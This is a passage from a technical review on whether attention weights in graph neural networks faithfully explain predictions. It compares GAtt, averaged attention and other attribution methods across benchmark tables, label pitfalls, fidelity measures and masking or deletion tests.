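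The table gives AUCs for three-layer networks with one attention head. Both tasks label edges, whereas Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues labelled nodes.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Averaged attention | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
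| Guided backpropagation | 0.623 | 0.526 | 0.895 | 0.725 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.536 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.506 |
| Random scores | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.500 |

GAtt beat averaged attention in every column, although both used the same attention weights. Much of the earlier evidence against attention on these node-level tasks may therefore be evidence against averaging the weights. The clearest case is GATv2 on Infection, where averaged attention did no better than random scores while GAtt reached 0.863. The network had clearly learned the task, since it classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly. When Shin and colleagues masked individual edges, GAtt also followed the network's output more closely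 than averaging did.

On BA-Shapes, GAtt has no real advantage over a plain gradient, since their scores differ by less than 0.003. Its high score of 0.959 could come partly from favouring edges close to the target. In example pictures, Shin and colleagues saw GAtt emphasise the edges nearest to the target even within a house. Their comparison doesn't include GAtt with equal attention weights, so it doesn't show how much of the score comes from the trained weights.

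FastDnX trains a simpler network to imitate the original, then explains the simpler network. It had the best scores on BA-Shapes for both original networks but was close to chance on Infection with GATv2. This is another reason to give BA-Shapes less weight, since a nearly perfect score there does not guarantee a useful explanation on a different task.

Attention does best against other methods on the Infection dataset. For the GAT, GAtt scored 0.998 and the next-best method, integrated gradients, scored 0.947. For GATv2, GAtt scored 0.863 and PGExplainer 0.818. GAtt also takes little compute, because it needs no training and gives the same answer every time. Shin and colleagues found it up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer when explaining 10,000 nodes.

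GATv2 classified 99.9% of Infection's test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for the GAT, but GAtt explained its predictions less accurately, as measured by AUC. One possible reason is that a GAT head must rank neighbours in the same order for every receiving node. This restriction may do little harm on Infection, where ranking infected neighbours first works for every receiving node, and it may keep the weights closer to the labelled path. GATv2 is less restricted and can therefore solve the task with weights that are harder to interpret. This is a guess based on two networks, and the table does not include variation between training runs, which was large in Knyazev and colleagues' experiments.

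Averaged attention has scored consistently on BA-Shapes. Ying and colleagues got 0.815, and Shin and colleagues got 0.798 and 0.788 with freshly trained networks. Across *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* and Shin and colleagues' table, GNNExplainer's scores range from 0.742 to 0.932 and PGExplainer's from 0.500 to 0.999. The setups differ (Shin and colleagues gave each node its degree as a feature to make training easier), but attention's poor reputation partly reflects comparisons with other methods' best scores.

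GAtt may not work equally well for every kind of edge attention. Shin and colleagues also tried it on SuperGAT, which bases its attention partly or wholly on the dot product of two nodes' vectors. In the example pictures, the correct edges stood out less clearly in the scores than they did for GAT or GATv2, especially on Infection. These results also don't show whether GAtt would have helped on Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' molecules, where the prediction is for the whole graph and there is no single target node to trace messages to.

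## When the labels differ from what the model uses

A low score against importance labels is evidence against attention as an explanation only if the network uses the labelled nodes. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that the network may not use them, and that even a perfectly faithful explanation can then score badly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections, which cover five problems. The examples that follow are simplified and do not come from their paper.

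### Five pitfalls

Suppose half the graphs in a dataset contain a triangle, half contain a ring of four nodes, and a network must tell them apart. The network can start from a constant score of 1 (the bias term), meaning "triangle", and subtract 2 if it detects a ring. On a triangle graph, the prediction comes entirely from the bias term. Deleting any node leaves the output at 1, so all nodes tie and the leave-one-out scores have an AUC of 0.5. On ring graphs, they have an AUC of 1. A faithful explanation therefore averages 0.75 over the dataset, even though it contains no errors. Attention has a further problem on triangle graphs because its weights must sum to one even when no node mattered.

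Redundant evidence has a similar effect. Suppose a network predicts whether a graph contains a triangle, and a graph has two separate ones. The labels mark all six triangle nodes, but deleting any one of them leaves the other triangle intact, so leave-one-out again scores 0.5. A method that searches for the smallest subgraph sufficient for the prediction will pick one triangle. Three of the six labelled nodes then rank above all other nodes and three tie with the unlabelled nodes, for an AUC of 0.75. Accepting either triangle as correct, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues did with benzene rings, raises the second method's score to 1 but doesn't help leave-one-out.

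A single motif can also contain more than the network needs. Himmelhuber and colleagues warn about BA-Shapes because motifs smaller than the labelled house are enough there. For example, a node in the middle of a house has three neighbours within the house, while the top and bottom nodes have two. If nodes in the base graph have more than three neighbours, a network can recognise a middle node just by counting its neighbours (leaving aside the noise edges and the edge that attaches the house). It then relies on three of the house's six edges, and an explanation that marks exactly those three has an AUC of 0.75. Averaged attention scored 0.815 on BA-Shapes in Ying and colleagues' comparison, so a score in that range is weak evidence of faithfulness by itself.

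Other labels are too easy to recover. If the task concerns node 1 in the five-node graph and the labels mark the triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3, ranking nodes by their distance from node 1 gives an AUC of 1 without using the model. Faber and colleagues give nearest neighbours and personalised PageRank as examples of such trivial explanations. Personalised PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting from the target. This pitfall lets an unfaithful explanation match a faithful one's score, without lowering the faithful one's score. GAtt's perfect score with completely even attention raised the same worry.

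A weak model is the most obvious problem. If a network trained on Colors mistakes blue for green, it counts three green nodes in the five-node graph instead of two. Its leave-one-out scores are a third each for nodes 1, 3 and 4. Each green node scores higher than the two red nodes and the same as the blue one, so the AUC is 0.83. The explanation correctly shows which nodes the network uses, but the network's mistake lowers the AUC.

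Finally, the architecture may make the network depend on unlabelled parts of the graph. Suppose the task is to predict whether node 3 has at least two green neighbours, and the network has a single layer that averages the colours of node 3 and its neighbours. The green share is 2 out of 4. Deleting node 1, which is green, lowers it to 1 out of 3, and deleting node 2, which is red, raises it to 2 out of 3. Each deletion changes the share by a sixth, so by this test the two neighbours matter equally. Blanking a node's colour instead of deleting the node changes the share by a quarter for node 1 and by zero for node 2, which agrees with the labels.

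Edge attention also averages, so this last problem applies directly to GATs. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) encountered it in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* when designing GraphMask, a method for finding edges that a network doesn't need. They observed that many edges may matter only for normalization. GraphMask therefore replaces an unneeded message with a learned constant vector, which keeps the number of messages the same.

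### Perfect accuracy by a different rule

Checking the network's accuracy guards against the weak-model problem, but it cannot show which rule an accurate network follows. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) demonstrate this in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*. They trained three kinds of network on four synthetic datasets, and the best network of each kind reached 100% accuracy in training, validation and testing. They used two conventional networks, a GIN and a graph convolution called GC, and a graph echo state network (GESN), whose message-passing weights are random and untrained.

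In the BA2Motif dataset, the network classifies random graphs by whether they have a house or a five-node ring attached. The labels mark the house or the ring. But a house has one more edge than a ring, so the average number of neighbours per node is 2.08 in every graph with a house and 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can classify all the graphs from that average without detecting a house. The same flaw affects two other datasets, BA2grid, where the network has to detect an attached grid, and GridHouse, where it has to detect a grid and a house together.

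Fontanesi and colleagues created a second set of labels for this rule, which marks the nodes with more than three neighbours, and scored the same explanations against both sets. The table shows AUCs for explanations from class activation mapping (CAM).

| Dataset | Labels | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | motif | 0.806 | 0.954 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | degree | 1.0 | 0.822 | 0.731 |
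| BA2Motif | motif | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| BA2Motif | degree | 1.0 | 0.812 | 0.965 |
| GridHouse | motif | 0.696 | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| GridHouse | degree | 1.0 | 0.847 | 0.9 |

CAM seems to explain the GESN poorly when judged by the original labels, but it explains the GESN perfectly on all three datasets when judged by the second set. Integrated gradients scored almost the same for this network, at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.987.

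The evidence about the other two networks is weaker. On BA2grid, CAM suggests that the GIN detects the grid, while integrated gradients fit the degree labels better (1.0 against 0.863). Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to using gradients on nodes whose features carry no information, where nodes with many neighbours have the most influence. They may be right, but it is circular to infer a network's rule from explanations that themselves need testing. A more direct check would use a graph on which the two rules give different answers. Adding one edge to the random part of a ring graph gives that graph the average degree of a house graph, and a network that then predicts "house" is using degree.

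In the fourth dataset, HouseColors, the task is to tell whether a graph contains a green house or a blue one. The average degree has the same range in both classes, which removes the alternative rule. Both explanation methods scored at least 0.94 against the original labels on every network, which suggests that much of the disagreement on the other datasets came from the data.

### Dark patches in MNIST-75sp

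The same reasoning casts doubt on the labels for MNIST-75sp. ChebyNet without attention was 97.4% accurate on clean digits, but its leave-one-out scores had an AUC of only 72. Unless the noisy test images account for the whole shortfall in AUC, either leave-one-out poorly measures what this network uses, or the network gets information from the dark background. Knyazev and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is an inference from their figures.

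Both possibilities make the attention AUC on this task hard to interpret. If leave-one-out is poor, there is no good measure of what the network relies on to compare the attention with. If the background matters, attention with a perfect AUC of 100 would leave out something the network uses. The 96.9% accuracy with the labels as attention weights doesn't show which possibility is right, because that network had those weights throughout its training. Deleting all the dark patches at once from the trained ChebyNet would be more informative. They would have to be deleted rather than set to zero brightness, because their brightness is already zero.

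### Tasks where the answer requires the labelled part

Researchers have responded by designing tasks that the network can solve in fewer ways. ShapeGGen, the generator in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, plants copies of a motif throughout one large graph so that every node has between 1 and $K$ of them in its immediate neighbourhood. A node's class is that number minus one. In the basic version, the motif is a house, $K$ is 2 and the graph has over 10,000 nodes. When a node has two motifs nearby, neither is redundant, because removing either one changes the correct class. The paper claims that the resulting labels avoid redundant explanations, weak predictors and trivially correct explanations.

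That claim is too strong. With $K$ equal to 2, every node is next to one or two houses, so a network can treat "one house" as the default and detect only the second, which is the bias-term problem again. ShapeGGen also gives each node some features that correlate with its class (4 out of 11 in the basic version), and a network could rely on those and ignore the houses. The features have their own labels, but the node labels stay the same whether the network uses the features or the houses.

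The node labels also include nodes that don't affect the class. A node's class depends on the motifs that touch its immediate neighbourhood, while the labels mark motif nodes anywhere within the network's receptive field, which is three steps in the basic version. Suppose a node has one house next to it and a whole second house two or three steps away. The second house doesn't affect the node's class, but the labels mark all ten house nodes. A faithful explanation of a perfect network would mark at most the five nodes in the first house, so its AUC would be at most 0.75.

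*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* also reports a faithfulness score, which needs no labels. It measures how much the prediction changes when only the highest-scoring parts of the graph are kept. Across the paper's ShapeGGen datasets, SubgraphX, a search-based method, was best on both label agreement and faithfulness. A gradient-based variant of CAM was second on label agreement, and the plain gradient was second on faithfulness.

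Schlichtkrull and colleagues' task is much smaller, and its labels are easier to defend. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, and each edge to the centre has a colour. Given two colours $x$ and $y$, the network must determine whether there are more $x$ edges than $y$ edges. The labels mark every $x$ edge and every $y$ edge. Their one-layer network classified every example correctly, and no network can do that in general without counting both colours. Colors has the same advantage, since a network that always counts correctly must respond to every green node.

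The table shows, in percent, how well several methods recovered the labelled edges. Precision is the share of selected edges that are labelled, recall is the share of labelled edges that are selected, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
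| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search removes as many edges as it can without changing the prediction. If a star has five $x$ edges and two $y$ edges, one $x$ edge alone still gives the answer "more $x$", so the search deletes the other six. If $y$ edges are at least as common, it can delete everything, because the network outputs "no" for an empty star. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the search starts from the prediction and finds a small graph that reproduces it, even though the network originally counted every edge. GraphMask avoids this by training one small network to select which edges to keep across many graphs, using only the information available to the original network when it computes each edge's message.

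Even here, a label doesn't settle what an explanation ought to contain. With five $x$ edges against two, deleting any single edge leaves the answer unchanged but moves the numerical score behind it, and the score is what shows the counting. Someone who wants to know what would be enough for the answer could reasonably prefer the single edge. The labels correctly identify the edges that a network must take into account to solve the task, which is a different question. The argument also depends on the network being right in general, and a perfect record on stars with 6 to 12 outer nodes is strong evidence of that only for stars of about that size.

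### Networks whose logic is known

Writing the network by hand removes the remaining doubt. *WOMBAT* (2026) provides 14 message-passing networks, each engineered to detect certain chemical motifs. It follows an earlier benchmark, True-to-the-model, whose classifiers also had hard-coded logic. If an explanation method misses the motif in such a network, the reason cannot be that the network learned something else.

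*WOMBAT* presents this as an improvement on *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), which has 50,000 molecules and seven tasks with known rules but tests explanations of trained networks. Because an explicit rule defines each task, *B-XAIC Dataset* can also avoid the problem by treating the rule itself as the model and computing each atom's exact contribution to the rule's output. This contribution is the atom's Shapley value, its average effect when atoms are added in every possible order.

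A trained network can predict accurately and still depart far from the rule. The networks' Shapley values matched the exact values almost perfectly on tasks where atoms contribute more or less separately, but much less well on tasks where many atoms matter only in combination. For some individual molecules in one task, the AUC fell to 0.10, so the network's values ranked the atoms nearly backwards, although its F1 for prediction was at least 0.92. Attention that described such a network faithfully would score very poorly against the labels.

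Neither approach is easy to apply to attention. The exact rule has no attention weights to test. A hand-built network could have them, but its builder would decide whether they were faithful, as in the small networks that output 2 on the five-node graph. Known logic is good for testing methods applied to a finished network, such as gradients, or a way of converting edge weights to scores, but only trained networks can show whether training produces faithful attention. A benchmark of hand-built networks also assumes that methods that work on tidy, engineered weights will work on learned ones.

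### Evaluating without labels

*Zorro* (2021) says that collecting the true explanation of a prediction is impossible, because it would be like asking the trained model what it was thinking. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of explanation methods, warns that a model may not have used the supposed ground truth. Both use a measure called RDT-Fidelity, which keeps the features that the explanation selects, replaces the rest with random values, and checks how often the prediction stays the same. For a network that predicts whether a graph contains a green node, selecting only node 1 or only node 4 of the five-node graph gets a perfect score. If both nodes were labelled important, though, either explanation would have an AUC of 0.75. Selecting the whole graph also gets a perfect RDT-Fidelity score, so the measure has to be paired with one that rewards small explanations.

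In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) built a larger framework on the principle that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, whatever an outside authority considers correct. They call their measure of faithfulness pertinence. To compute it for edges, they remove edges from the graph one by one, highest score first, until the prediction changes or 100 have been removed. They then remove the same number in random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the output strictly more than the random order, averaged over many random orders. If the prediction changes after four removals and the explanation's order has lowered the output more at three of those steps, the score for that comparison is 0.75. A random explanation should score about 0.5.

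This procedure handles redundancy better than leave-one-out does because the removals accumulate. Once the first of two triangles is gone, the second becomes necessary. But the procedure has trouble with default classes. If a prediction comes from the bias term, no removal changes the output, so every step is a tie. Ties count as failures, so even a faithful explanation gets 0. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 without the explanation being worse than random, but in their practical guidelines they still advise rejecting anything below 0.5.

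They tested eight methods on ten tasks, using two-layer GCNs and GATs, and generated about two million explanations. Their findings look very different from some label-based results. The next table lists their edge pertinence for node classification alongside the AUCs that Shin and colleagues found for a GAT on BA-Shapes.

| Method | AUC against labels | Edge pertinence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.956 | 0.68 |
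| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.623 | 0.84 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.43 |

The two methods that agreed best with the labels did much worse than integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on pertinence. The comparison is not controlled, because the pertinence scores are averaged over three datasets (including BA-Shapes) and two architectures, but it shows how much a method's ranking can depend on the choice of test. GraphMask is a more extreme case, with an F1 of 99.4 on its own star task but the worst edge pertinence of the methods compared here.

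Some evidence suggests that labels do reflect what the model uses. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores explanations without labels, by whether removing the selected part changes the prediction and whether that part alone preserves it. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules, the ranking of methods by this score correlated strongly with their ranking by labels. If this held generally, labels would be a reasonable stand-in for faithfulness, at least for choosing between methods. But three datasets are few, and even with a strong correlation between rankings, the label-based assessment of any one method, including attention, could still be wrong.

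Label-free scores also depend on the assumptions behind whatever change they make to the graph. Nerini and colleagues' results will be hard for outsiders to check because their software is proprietary. Their benchmark does not directly evaluate attention, even though half of its architectures were GATs. The benchmark required every method to score node features as well as edges, and attention weights apply only to edges. Edge pertinence needs only a ranking of the edges, so it could be used to test both averaged attention and GAtt.

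## Tests that change the graph or the attention and watch the output

Many label-free tests of graph attention resemble tests from a 2019 dispute about language models. The networks in that dispute turned each word of a text into a vector that usually also reflected the surrounding words, and predicted from a softmax-weighted average of these vectors. Node attention after message passing has the same form, so the arguments apply to graphs with little change.

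### The dispute over attention in language models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) held the word vectors of each text fixed and searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the output almost unchanged. They often found very different weights. Anyone who explains a prediction by its most attended word then has to say why the alternative weights, which are highest on other words, would not explain it equally well. Jain and Wallace also compared the original weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The word rankings agreed only weakly when the word vectors included a lot of context, and better when each vector depended on its own word alone. This comparison is the stronger part of their case because it concerns the weights that the networks actually used.

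Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no network had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text, whereas a network computes its weights by one rule for all texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues later raised a similar objection to Brunner and colleagues' proof. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. How much the attention could change depended on the dataset, but it was generally less than the text-by-text search had suggested. They also put each set of weights into a simpler network that processed words one at a time. The original weights helped this network more than those from the new networks did, so they did carry information about the words.

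They also trained networks with equal weights on every word. On some datasets, these did about as well as networks with learned attention, so those tasks did not need attention and those datasets could not show whether attention explains anything. They also questioned whether an explanation has to be the only one possible.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attended items and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, the same operation used to derive the removal formula earlier. Removing the item with the highest weight tended to change the output more than removing a random one, but it often left the decision the same. They then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals, and rankings that used gradients often needed fewer than attention did. In a weighted average, the gradient of the output with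 respect to a weight is that item's value, which the weight leaves out, and this may explain the difference. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy and fallible guide to importance.

This last result is the hardest for defenders of attention to answer, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections apply to substitute weights, while Serrano and Smith started from the weights the network had computed and removed items from its average.

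Shin and colleagues point out that GNN research has had no comparable debate. The equal-weights test is easy to apply to graphs, since a network that averages each node's neighbours is much like a GAT with equal attention weights. The earlier results for networks without attention suggest that some of Brody and colleagues' benchmarks and the ordinary Colors graphs do not need attention, so they cannot show whether it explains anything. Nobody seems to have published a graph version of Jain and Wallace's search or of the adversarial training. GNN researchers have mostly adopted the removal test.

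### Why deletion produces unfamiliar graphs

Deleting one carbon atom from a benzene ring leaves an open chain whose end atoms lack a bond, which is unlike anything in a training set of real molecules. If the network's output changes, the cause may be the missing atom or the unfamiliar structure, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which. Similarly, deleting an edge from a house in BA-Shapes leaves a shape that may be rare or absent in the training graph.

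Retraining the network on damaged inputs keeps them from being unfamiliar when it is tested. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the damaged images and measured the drop in accuracy. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network was still more than 60% accurate on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, so much of the harm that deletion does to a fixed network must come from unfamiliarity. Several popular attribution methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) adapted the idea to graphs in *GInX-Eval* by removing edges and then fine-tuning the network, and also found that many methods, including gradient-based ones, were no better than random.

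Retraining creates a new problem because it tests a different network from the one we want to explain. Suppose every Colors graph has as many red nodes as green ones, and the original network counts the green ones. If we delete all the green nodes and retrain, the new network can count the red ones instead without losing accuracy. The test would then suggest that green nodes are unimportant, although the original network used only them. Blanking the green nodes is worse, because the retrained network could count the blanks without needing any red nodes. Retraining measures how much information about the answer remains in the graph, which is more a property of the task than of the network.

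Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, recommend including inputs with randomly removed parts in the network's training. Inputs with deletions then resemble the training data, and the test applies to the network that people will use. This doesn't help with networks already trained without such inputs.

### Setting one edge's score to zero

Shin and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar graphs by leaving the graph intact and changing the attention. They took one edge at a time, set its attention score to zero before the softmax, and let the softmax recompute the weights. Setting the weight itself to zero after the softmax would have left the other weights summing to less than one, which never happens in a normal run.

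They did this on seven datasets. Four are citation networks, where linked papers tend to share a topic, and three are networks of university web pages, where linked pages tend to belong to different classes. In each dataset, they picked 100 target nodes at random and masked every edge that could affect them. They then correlated the edges' attribution scores with the drop in the probability of the predicted class. The table gives these correlations for two-layer models with one attention head. GAtt is the method that follows attention along each path to the target, and "averaged" means the mean attention weight over layers.

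| Dataset | GAT, GAtt | GAT, averaged | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| Citeseer | 0.852 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| Pubmed | 0.881 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| Arxiv | 0.779 | 0.079 | 0.055 | −0.059 |
| Cornell | 0.809 | 0.339 | 0.266 | 0.021 |
| Texas | 0.782 | 0.368 | 0.080 | −0.041 |
| Wisconsin | 0.690 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.056 |

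For the original GAT, GAtt beats averaging by a wide margin on every dataset. Random scores had correlations close to zero.

GAtt performs much worse on GATv2 than on GAT. On Cora, it accounts for about 72% of the variance in the confidence drop for GAT and about 1% for GATv2. Its best correlation for GATv2, across seven datasets and two network depths, was 0.27. With three layers on Wisconsin, the correlation was 0.032, slightly lower than for random scores. Shin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable" once the weights are combined properly, and they discuss the two architectures together. Their evidence supports this conclusion for GAT, but for GATv2 it mainly shows that GAtt usually performs less poorly than averaging.

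GATv2 looks much better on one of their measures, an AUC for predicting whether masking an edge changes the predicted class. On Cora with a two-layer GATv2, GAtt scored 0.96, compared with 0.62 for averaging. But a method can score high on this measure without using the attention weights. Suppose 500 edges can affect a target node, five of them touch it, and the only edge whose masking changes the prediction is one of those five. A method that ranks those five edges first, in random order, has an expected AUC of 0.996.

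Masking an edge may also have changed the predicted class very rarely. Random scores should have an AUC of about 0.5, but on Pubmed with the two-layer GATv2 their AUC was 0.13. A deviation that large is likely only if very few masked edges changed a prediction. If so, GAtt's AUC of 0.997 on the same network is also based on very few cases.

### When a zero raises the weight

Masking is supposed to weaken an edge, but a score of zero is not the lowest possible score. The exponential of zero is 1, so the masked edge's new weight is

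$$\alpha_j' = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq j}e^{s_k}}.$$

The new weight is lower than the old weight if $s_j$ was positive and higher if $s_j$ was negative. The sign of $s_j$ can't be determined from the weights, because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. In the table below, a node receives four messages. The scores −1, −3, −3, −3 and the scores 3, 1, 1, 1 give identical weights, but masking a message raises its weight in the first case and lowers it in the second.

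| Masked edge | Original weight | New weight, negative scores | New weight, positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edge | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Any one of the others | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

Masking an edge with a positive score lowers its weight, as intended, and the most attended edge loses the most. If the scores are negative, every masked edge gains weight instead, and the edges with little attention gain the most. If the messages differ enough, masking an edge with little attention could then change the output more than masking the most attended one. The sign of the change may also flip. In a citation network, giving more weight to a neighbour with the same topic would usually raise the network's confidence, which the test would record as a negative drop.

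This may explain part of the gap between the architectures. The original GAT applies LeakyReLU last, which typically shrinks negative scores to a fifth of their size. A score of −3 would have to be −15 before that step, so large differences between GAT's weights are more likely to come from positive scores. GATv2 instead multiplies by a learned vector last, so its scores can be as negative as they are positive. Shin and colleagues do not report the signs of the scores, so this remains a guess. A simple check would be to repeat the test with a very low score in place of zero. That always lowers the weight and still leaves the weights summing to one, although it comes close to deleting the message. The GATv2 correlations would rise if the mask had caused the low values, and stay near 0.1 if the weights had.

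### Why changing attention favours attention

For a single weighted average, the effect of any such mask is easy to write down. If masking moves edge $j$'s weight from $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha_j'$, the output changes by

$$y-y' = (\alpha_j-\alpha_j')(v_j-y_{-j}),$$

where $v_j$ is the value of the message and $y_{-j}$ is the average of the others. When the mask works as intended and $\alpha_j'$ is small, the change is close to $\alpha_j(v_j - y_{-j})$. The attention weight is a factor in the very quantity that it is supposed to predict. Even a network that assigned its weights by lottery would show some correlation, because an edge with little weight has little to lose.

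The test is still valid, because the network does use the weights, and an edge that gets a high weight by chance does have more influence. But a high correlation does not show that the weights reflect anything about the nodes, or that they would predict the effect of changing a node's features, which can reach the target by several paths. Gradients and mask-based methods don't have this built-in advantage. In the masking experiment, Shin and colleagues compared GAtt only with averaged attention and random scores, so the experiment cannot show that attention is more faithful than gradients or mask-based methods.

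Distance matters too, because an edge far from the target has both a low GAtt score and a small effect. A pool with many distant edges near zero and a few close edges well above zero will have a high correlation almost regardless of how the close edges rank. One of Shin and colleagues' variants of GAtt gives some idea of how much this contributes. It adds an edge's weight each time the edge occurs on a path to the target, without multiplying by the later weights. On Cora with two layers, the variant had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the full method and 0.18 for averaging. Most of the improvement over averaging therefore came from taking the target's position into account. With three layers, the variant fell to 0.64 while GAtt stayed at 0.86, so the multiplication matters more in deeper networks. As in the label-based comparison, there is no test of GAtt with even weights.

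### Deleting regions of a photograph

A more recent experiment removes nodes instead of masking edges. In *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026) trained a network to recognise how a photograph is composed, for instance around a single centred shape or a curve. A separate model divides each image into seven regions, which become the nodes of a GAT. A region's importance is the sum of its outgoing attention weights.

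Behrad and colleagues describe an outgoing weight as the attention that one node assigns to another. If each node's softmax produced those weights, they would sum to one for every region, and their sums could not rank the regions. The score makes sense only as the total weight that the nodes give to a region's messages, which is presumably what the team computed.

They removed regions one at a time by setting their vectors to zero, in three orders: highest importance first, lowest importance first, and random. After each removal they recorded how far the network's confidence in its original predictions had fallen. Plotting this fall against the share of regions removed gives a deletion curve. The area between the highest-first and random curves was 0.145, and the area between the random and lowest-first curves was 0.104. Because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, each area equals the average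 gap between the two curves. On average, then, removing the most attended regions first lowered confidence by about 14 percentage points more than random removal.

The first removal lowered confidence by 0.180 when the region was the most attended one and by 0.037 when it was random. Since a random choice picks each of the seven regions equally often, the seven single removals must lower confidence by a total of about 0.26. The most attended region accounts for 0.18 of that, which leaves an average of about 0.013 for each of the others. Keeping only the three most attended regions gave an F1 score of 74%, compared with 37% for the three least attended and 80% for all seven.

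This is good evidence that the weights pick out the regions this network depends on, with two reservations. Removing all seven regions lowered confidence by only about 0.40, because constant terms in the network remain active, and an image with blank regions is as unfamiliar to the network as a broken molecule. More importantly, the network predicts from the region vectors joined to the GAT's output, so a region can influence the prediction without passing through attention. Setting its vector to zero removes the region's influence through both routes, so the experiment shows that attention is a good indicator of a region's effect, but not that the effect passes through the attention. This may not matter to a user who wants to know which part of a picture mattered, but it leaves the same gap as the earlier two-branch network for someone who wants to know how the network works.

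The result may also be specific to the task. When the same architecture predicted an overall composition score for paintings, its attention was nearly even across regions, though its predictions still correlated with the human scores at 0.54. Behrad and colleagues ran the deletion test only on the photographs, and nearly even weights would have given little basis for ranking the regions.

### How little it takes to beat random removal

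Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, report a more extreme ratio for hypergraphs, where one edge can join any number of nodes. Their network scores a node by adding up its neighbours' contributions, each multiplied by a learned attention weight, and most of these weights are zero. They removed the neighbours with the highest weights, rescaled the remaining weights, and compared the fall in the predicted class's probability with the fall after removing neighbours at random. The table shows the results for NTU2012, a dataset of 3D objects, and Pokec, a social network.

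| Neighbours removed | NTU2012, highest weights | NTU2012, random | NTU2012 ratio | Pokec ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0017 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0387 | 0.0128 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.0419 | 0.0248 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Removing the top neighbour had 12.2 times the effect of removing a random one, but that effect was less than half a percentage point. Replacing the most important fifth of a node's own features with average values lowered the probability by 50 percentage points. The network depends mostly on the node's own features, so the weights may rank the neighbours correctly and still explain very little of the prediction.

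Much of the ratio also comes from weights that are zero. In an example that Feng and colleagues describe, 7 of 52 candidate neighbours have a nonzero weight, so removing a random neighbour changes nothing in 45 cases out of 52. If the seven were equally influential, removing any of them would have 7.4 times the average effect of a random removal. A ratio of that size shows that the weights separate neighbours the network uses from those it cannot use, which follows from the architecture, but it gives no evidence about whether the weights rank the seven correctly.

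Random removal is an easy baseline to beat on graphs in general, because most nodes and edges in a large graph have almost no effect on a given prediction. Any score that tends to favour close, well-connected or large parts of the input will therefore beat a random one. A harder test would compare attention with distance, degree or region size, or shuffle the weights among neighbours whose weights are all nonzero. Serrano and Smith ran a similarly hard test by comparing attention with gradients, and attention often did worse.

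In a version of their network that classifies hyperedges, Feng and colleagues ranked the sources by weight times value instead of by weight. On a network of metabolic reactions, removing the ten largest of these contributions for each prediction lowered the AUC by 4.7 points, about two thirds of the loss from removing all the context. Removing ten random ones had no measurable effect. Because the classifier's output is an exact sum, the product measures each source's share directly, which the weight alone could not do.

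### Masking objects in laser scans

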